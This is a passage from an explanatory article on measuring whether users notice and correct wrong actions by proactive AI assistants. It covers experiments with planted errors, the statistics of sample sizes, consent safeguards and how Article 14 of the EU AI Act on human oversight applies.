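7. Remove any planted error that is about to cause trouble, and tell users everything at the end.

| What to record | Good evidence | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user changes, cancels or asks about the action, or later describes it without a hint | Counting an opened notification |
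| Understanding | The user can say who acted, what triggered it and what the assistant assumed | Settling for "the AI got it wrong" |
| Time taken | Hours until the correction, compared with a reversal window set in advance | Leaving out errors that nobody found |
| Lasting correction | The same trigger occurs two weeks later and the assistant doesn't repeat the error | Counting an undo as a correction |

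Teams can easily mismeasure how long users take to find errors. If users find 40 of 100 planted errors, half of those within three hours, then three hours is the median time only for the errors they found. It would be wrong to report it as the typical time for all the planted errors, because users never found most of them.

Step 3 is the hardest, because a booking is wrong only if Maria doesn't want it. The team could ask about her habits in a long questionnaire when she joins, learn that she never takes calls before nine, and plant a call at 8.30 some weeks later. At the end, before saying which actions were planted, the team should show her the booking and ask whether she wanted it. She may say yes to excuse having missed it, so the team should report results with and without the planted actions that users said they wanted.

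Tang and colleagues would also record near misses, unauthorised actions, exposure of sensitive data, and whether the assistant's explanations match what it did. If Maria stops a wrong invitation a minute before it goes out, the near miss causes no damage but shows how little time she had to catch it.

### The same action with and without a request

People also overlook errors in work they asked for, so when users rarely notice an assistant's wrong actions, the lack of a request isn't necessarily the cause. To isolate its effect, a team has to compare how often users notice the same wrong action with and without a request.

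Maria could begin by listing weekly chores she is happy to leave to the assistant, such as arranging team calls or booking a table for lunch, so that it has the same permission for all of them. A program then picks half of the chores at random. Maria types a request for those each Monday, and the assistant does the rest unasked. The team plants the same kinds of error in both halves, with identical notices, and swaps the halves midway through the study. If Maria catches 50% of the errors in requested chores and 30% in the others, the 20-point difference estimates how much the lack of a request reduces the share of errors she notices.

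The comparison works only for errors that can occur in both halves, such as a wrong time or a wrong person. It leaves out meetings Maria never wanted, because she would not have requested them. Those errors may be the hardest to catch, so the full difference between requested and unrequested actions could be larger than the test measures.

The team can also have the assistant do nothing on some occasions, chosen at random, to measure whether users are better off when it acts. Tang and colleagues recommend randomising individual decisions in this way, where ethics approval and safety allow, because nobody can observe the same Thursday both with and without the booking. Good oversight doesn't show that users benefit, since Maria could catch every error and still find the assistant more trouble than it is worth.

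### Has anyone run such a test?

Researchers have run parts of this study, but it is unclear whether anyone has published all of it. Tang and colleagues compare 13 datasets and studies of proactive systems. Eleven measured no outcomes for people. Another followed 12 people for about an hour as they used smart glasses. The last covered 1,508 students over a semester but deliberately didn't link students to their queries, so it couldn't track whether any individual's checking declined. The 13 are a selection, so a comparison of requested and unrequested actions may exist elsewhere.

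The experiments that planted errors, such as *Looks Fine to Me*, Anthropic's test with a dangerous command and Yan's simulated day, involved work that people had asked the assistant to do. None of them had people use an assistant for weeks to see which errors they found.

Simulated users would be cheaper. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose them for testing proactive coding agents but present no measurements. Simulation suits the last row of the table above, since a team can repeat the same trigger a thousand times and see whether a correction lasts. It can't supply the first row, because the designer decides how many notices a simulated Maria misses, and the test is supposed to measure that number.

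### How many errors are left standing

Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 unrequested actions and 50 are wrong. Users notice 40% of the errors (20), notice 75% of those in time to correct them (15), and correct 80% of those (12), so 38 errors remain. A team can use these rates to estimate whether a better model or better notices would reduce that number more.

| Change | Wrong actions | Noticed | Repaired | Left standing |
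|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 12 | 38 |
| Errors halved | 25 | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| Errors halved, noticing falls to 20% | 25 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Noticing doubled to 80% | 50 | 40 | 24 | 26 |

Halving the number of errors helps more than doubling the rate at which users notice them. This holds even if users of the better model notice no errors, because 25 errors would remain, compared with 26 if the noticing rate doubled. With the original model, even perfect noticing would leave 20 errors, since users would find some too late or fail to correct them. A team that can halve its error rate should do so.

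However, the total can hide an increase in uncorrected serious errors. Suppose 5 of the original 50 errors are serious, such as giving a stranger the user's address, and the new model eliminates only minor ones. Users used to repair 24% of errors, so an average of 3.8 serious ones remained. If users notice only 20% of errors, they repair 12%, and 4.4 serious ones remain. Doubling the original noticing rate would have reduced that number to 2.6. These figures assume that users can still do something useful about a serious error once they notice it, which isn't always true when an address has been shared. Tang and colleagues recommend weighting harm by severity, and a team should at least calculate the table separately for serious errors before it releases a new model.

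### How many errors to plant

Suppose the assistant takes five unrequested actions a day for each user, or 140 in four weeks. If 5% are wrong, each user faces seven real errors. Planting two more raises the error rate to about 6.3%, an increase few people would notice. A hundred users would give 200 planted errors.

If users notice 60 of the 200, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of roughly

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 6.4 percentage points

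The Wilson method, a more accurate way to calculate intervals for percentages, gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The test can therefore rule out that users notice half of the errors, but it can't distinguish a product whose users notice 28% of errors from one whose users notice 34%.

It would be easier to recruit 20 people and plant ten errors with each, but the result would be less precise. Some people check everything and others almost nothing, so ten errors shown to one person provide less information than ten shown to ten people. Statisticians allow for this with

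effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of errors, *m* is the number per person, and *ρ* is how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.2, giving 20 people ten errors each provides only as much information as about 71 independent errors, and the interval widens to between 21% and 41%. Giving 100 people two errors each provides as much as 167, and the interval hardly changes.

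Comparing two conditions requires more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors users notice, a team needs about 350 in each condition. For a rise from 30% to 50%, about 90 are enough. Both figures assume independent errors, so they are minimums if each person receives several.

Assistants that make few errors are harder to test. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, a user encounters an average of 0.7 real errors in four weeks, so planting two more nearly quadruples the error rate. The team then has to recruit more people and plant one error for each, or run the test for longer.

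### Why the results may look too good

Users who expect errors look for them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, although practice may explain part of the increase. A team should therefore give no feedback until the test is over. Planting errors too often alerts users much as a warning would, because people who find three mistakes in a week will start to check everything.

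New users are also more careful. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and a two-week trial would miss a similar decline over months. Recruiting people who already use the assistant helps, as does reporting how often they notice wrong actions each week instead of one overall average.

People who volunteer for a study of an AI product probably know more about it and take more interest in its notices than the average customer. A team can invite a random sample of customers and publish the share who agreed, but it can't make the others take part. Some participants will also drop out. If someone turns the assistant off because they found a planted error, the team should count them as having noticed it.

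The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Success in *Looks Fine to Me* varied greatly from task to task, so a team could get almost any result by choosing which errors to plant. The best check is to review a random sample of the assistant's real actions for each user at the end of the test and find out which of the wrong ones the user had noticed. If users noticed 30% of the planted errors but 12% of the real ones, the 12% is the better estimate of how often they notice wrong actions.

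Nearly all of these problems make users look more watchful than they are. A poor result is therefore more trustworthy than a good one.

### Consent, and people who never agreed

Participants have to agree to the test, but a full description would alert them to the mistakes they are supposed to notice. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the assistant may sometimes behave differently during the study, that these changes will never affect certain areas, such as money, health or legal matters, and that the team will explain the details afterwards. They can leave at any time and have their data deleted once they know what happened. A line in the terms of service that permits "testing" isn't enough, because few customers would expect it to cover deliberate mistakes in their calendars.

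The team can measure how much the wording matters by explicitly telling a random half of the participants about the planted errors. If that half notices 45% of the errors and the other half notices 30%, the explicit warning makes a large difference. If both halves notice the same share after the first few weeks, future studies can give everyone the explicit warning.

Dana hasn't agreed to take part in the study, and a planted invitation could make her travel for nothing, so it mustn't reach her. Planted errors should stay within the participant's own accounts or involve only people who have also joined the study, such as a colleague who knows that some invitations may be false. This makes the test safer but less realistic, because normally a puzzled reply from Dana is one way Maria might learn of the error.

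Participants can also spread the harm by acting on a planted error. Maria may see a false meeting scheduled for Thursday and cancel a real one to make room for it. If she hasn't corrected the error well before Thursday, the program that planted the meeting should remove it and record the error as missed. If the participants are employees, their managers shouldn't see individual results, or the test becomes a way to punish them for the product's design.

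### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text of that article of the AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to

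- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it safely.

The AI Act's article on human oversight comes close to requiring that people can notice, understand and correct wrong actions. But it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and an overseer who is well aware of automation bias can still miss a wrong booking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to be aware of the bias. A test with planted errors would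 give a regulator firmer evidence than training material about overreliance.

Technical standards could fill in the details, but Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They have published one, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical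 infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

Managing a private diary isn't among these areas, so Maria's assistant would probably fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents, but that its high-risk requirements apply only to those that count as high-risk.

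General assistants may count as high-risk more often than their makers expect. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company markets an assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the assistant's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Suppose a company advertises that its assistant can run a manager's whole inbox, including sorting job applications. Selecting job applicants is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the assistant could be high-risk even for customers who only use it to book lunch.

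Adding an approval button doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category either, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, as the European Commission explains in the same draft. The Commission would also judge linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, which an assistant that infers wishes from behaviour may well do. The draft, from May 2026, isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

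Even if an assistant is high-risk, Article 14 is poorly suited to private users. It requires the provider to equip the people a "deployer" assigns to oversee the system. The Act's definition of a deployer, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If Maria's employer gives her the assistant, the employer is the deployer and can assign someone to oversee it. If she buys it for herself, the provider still has to design it for effective oversight, but there is no deployer to train her, give her time to check its actions or find out whether she does.
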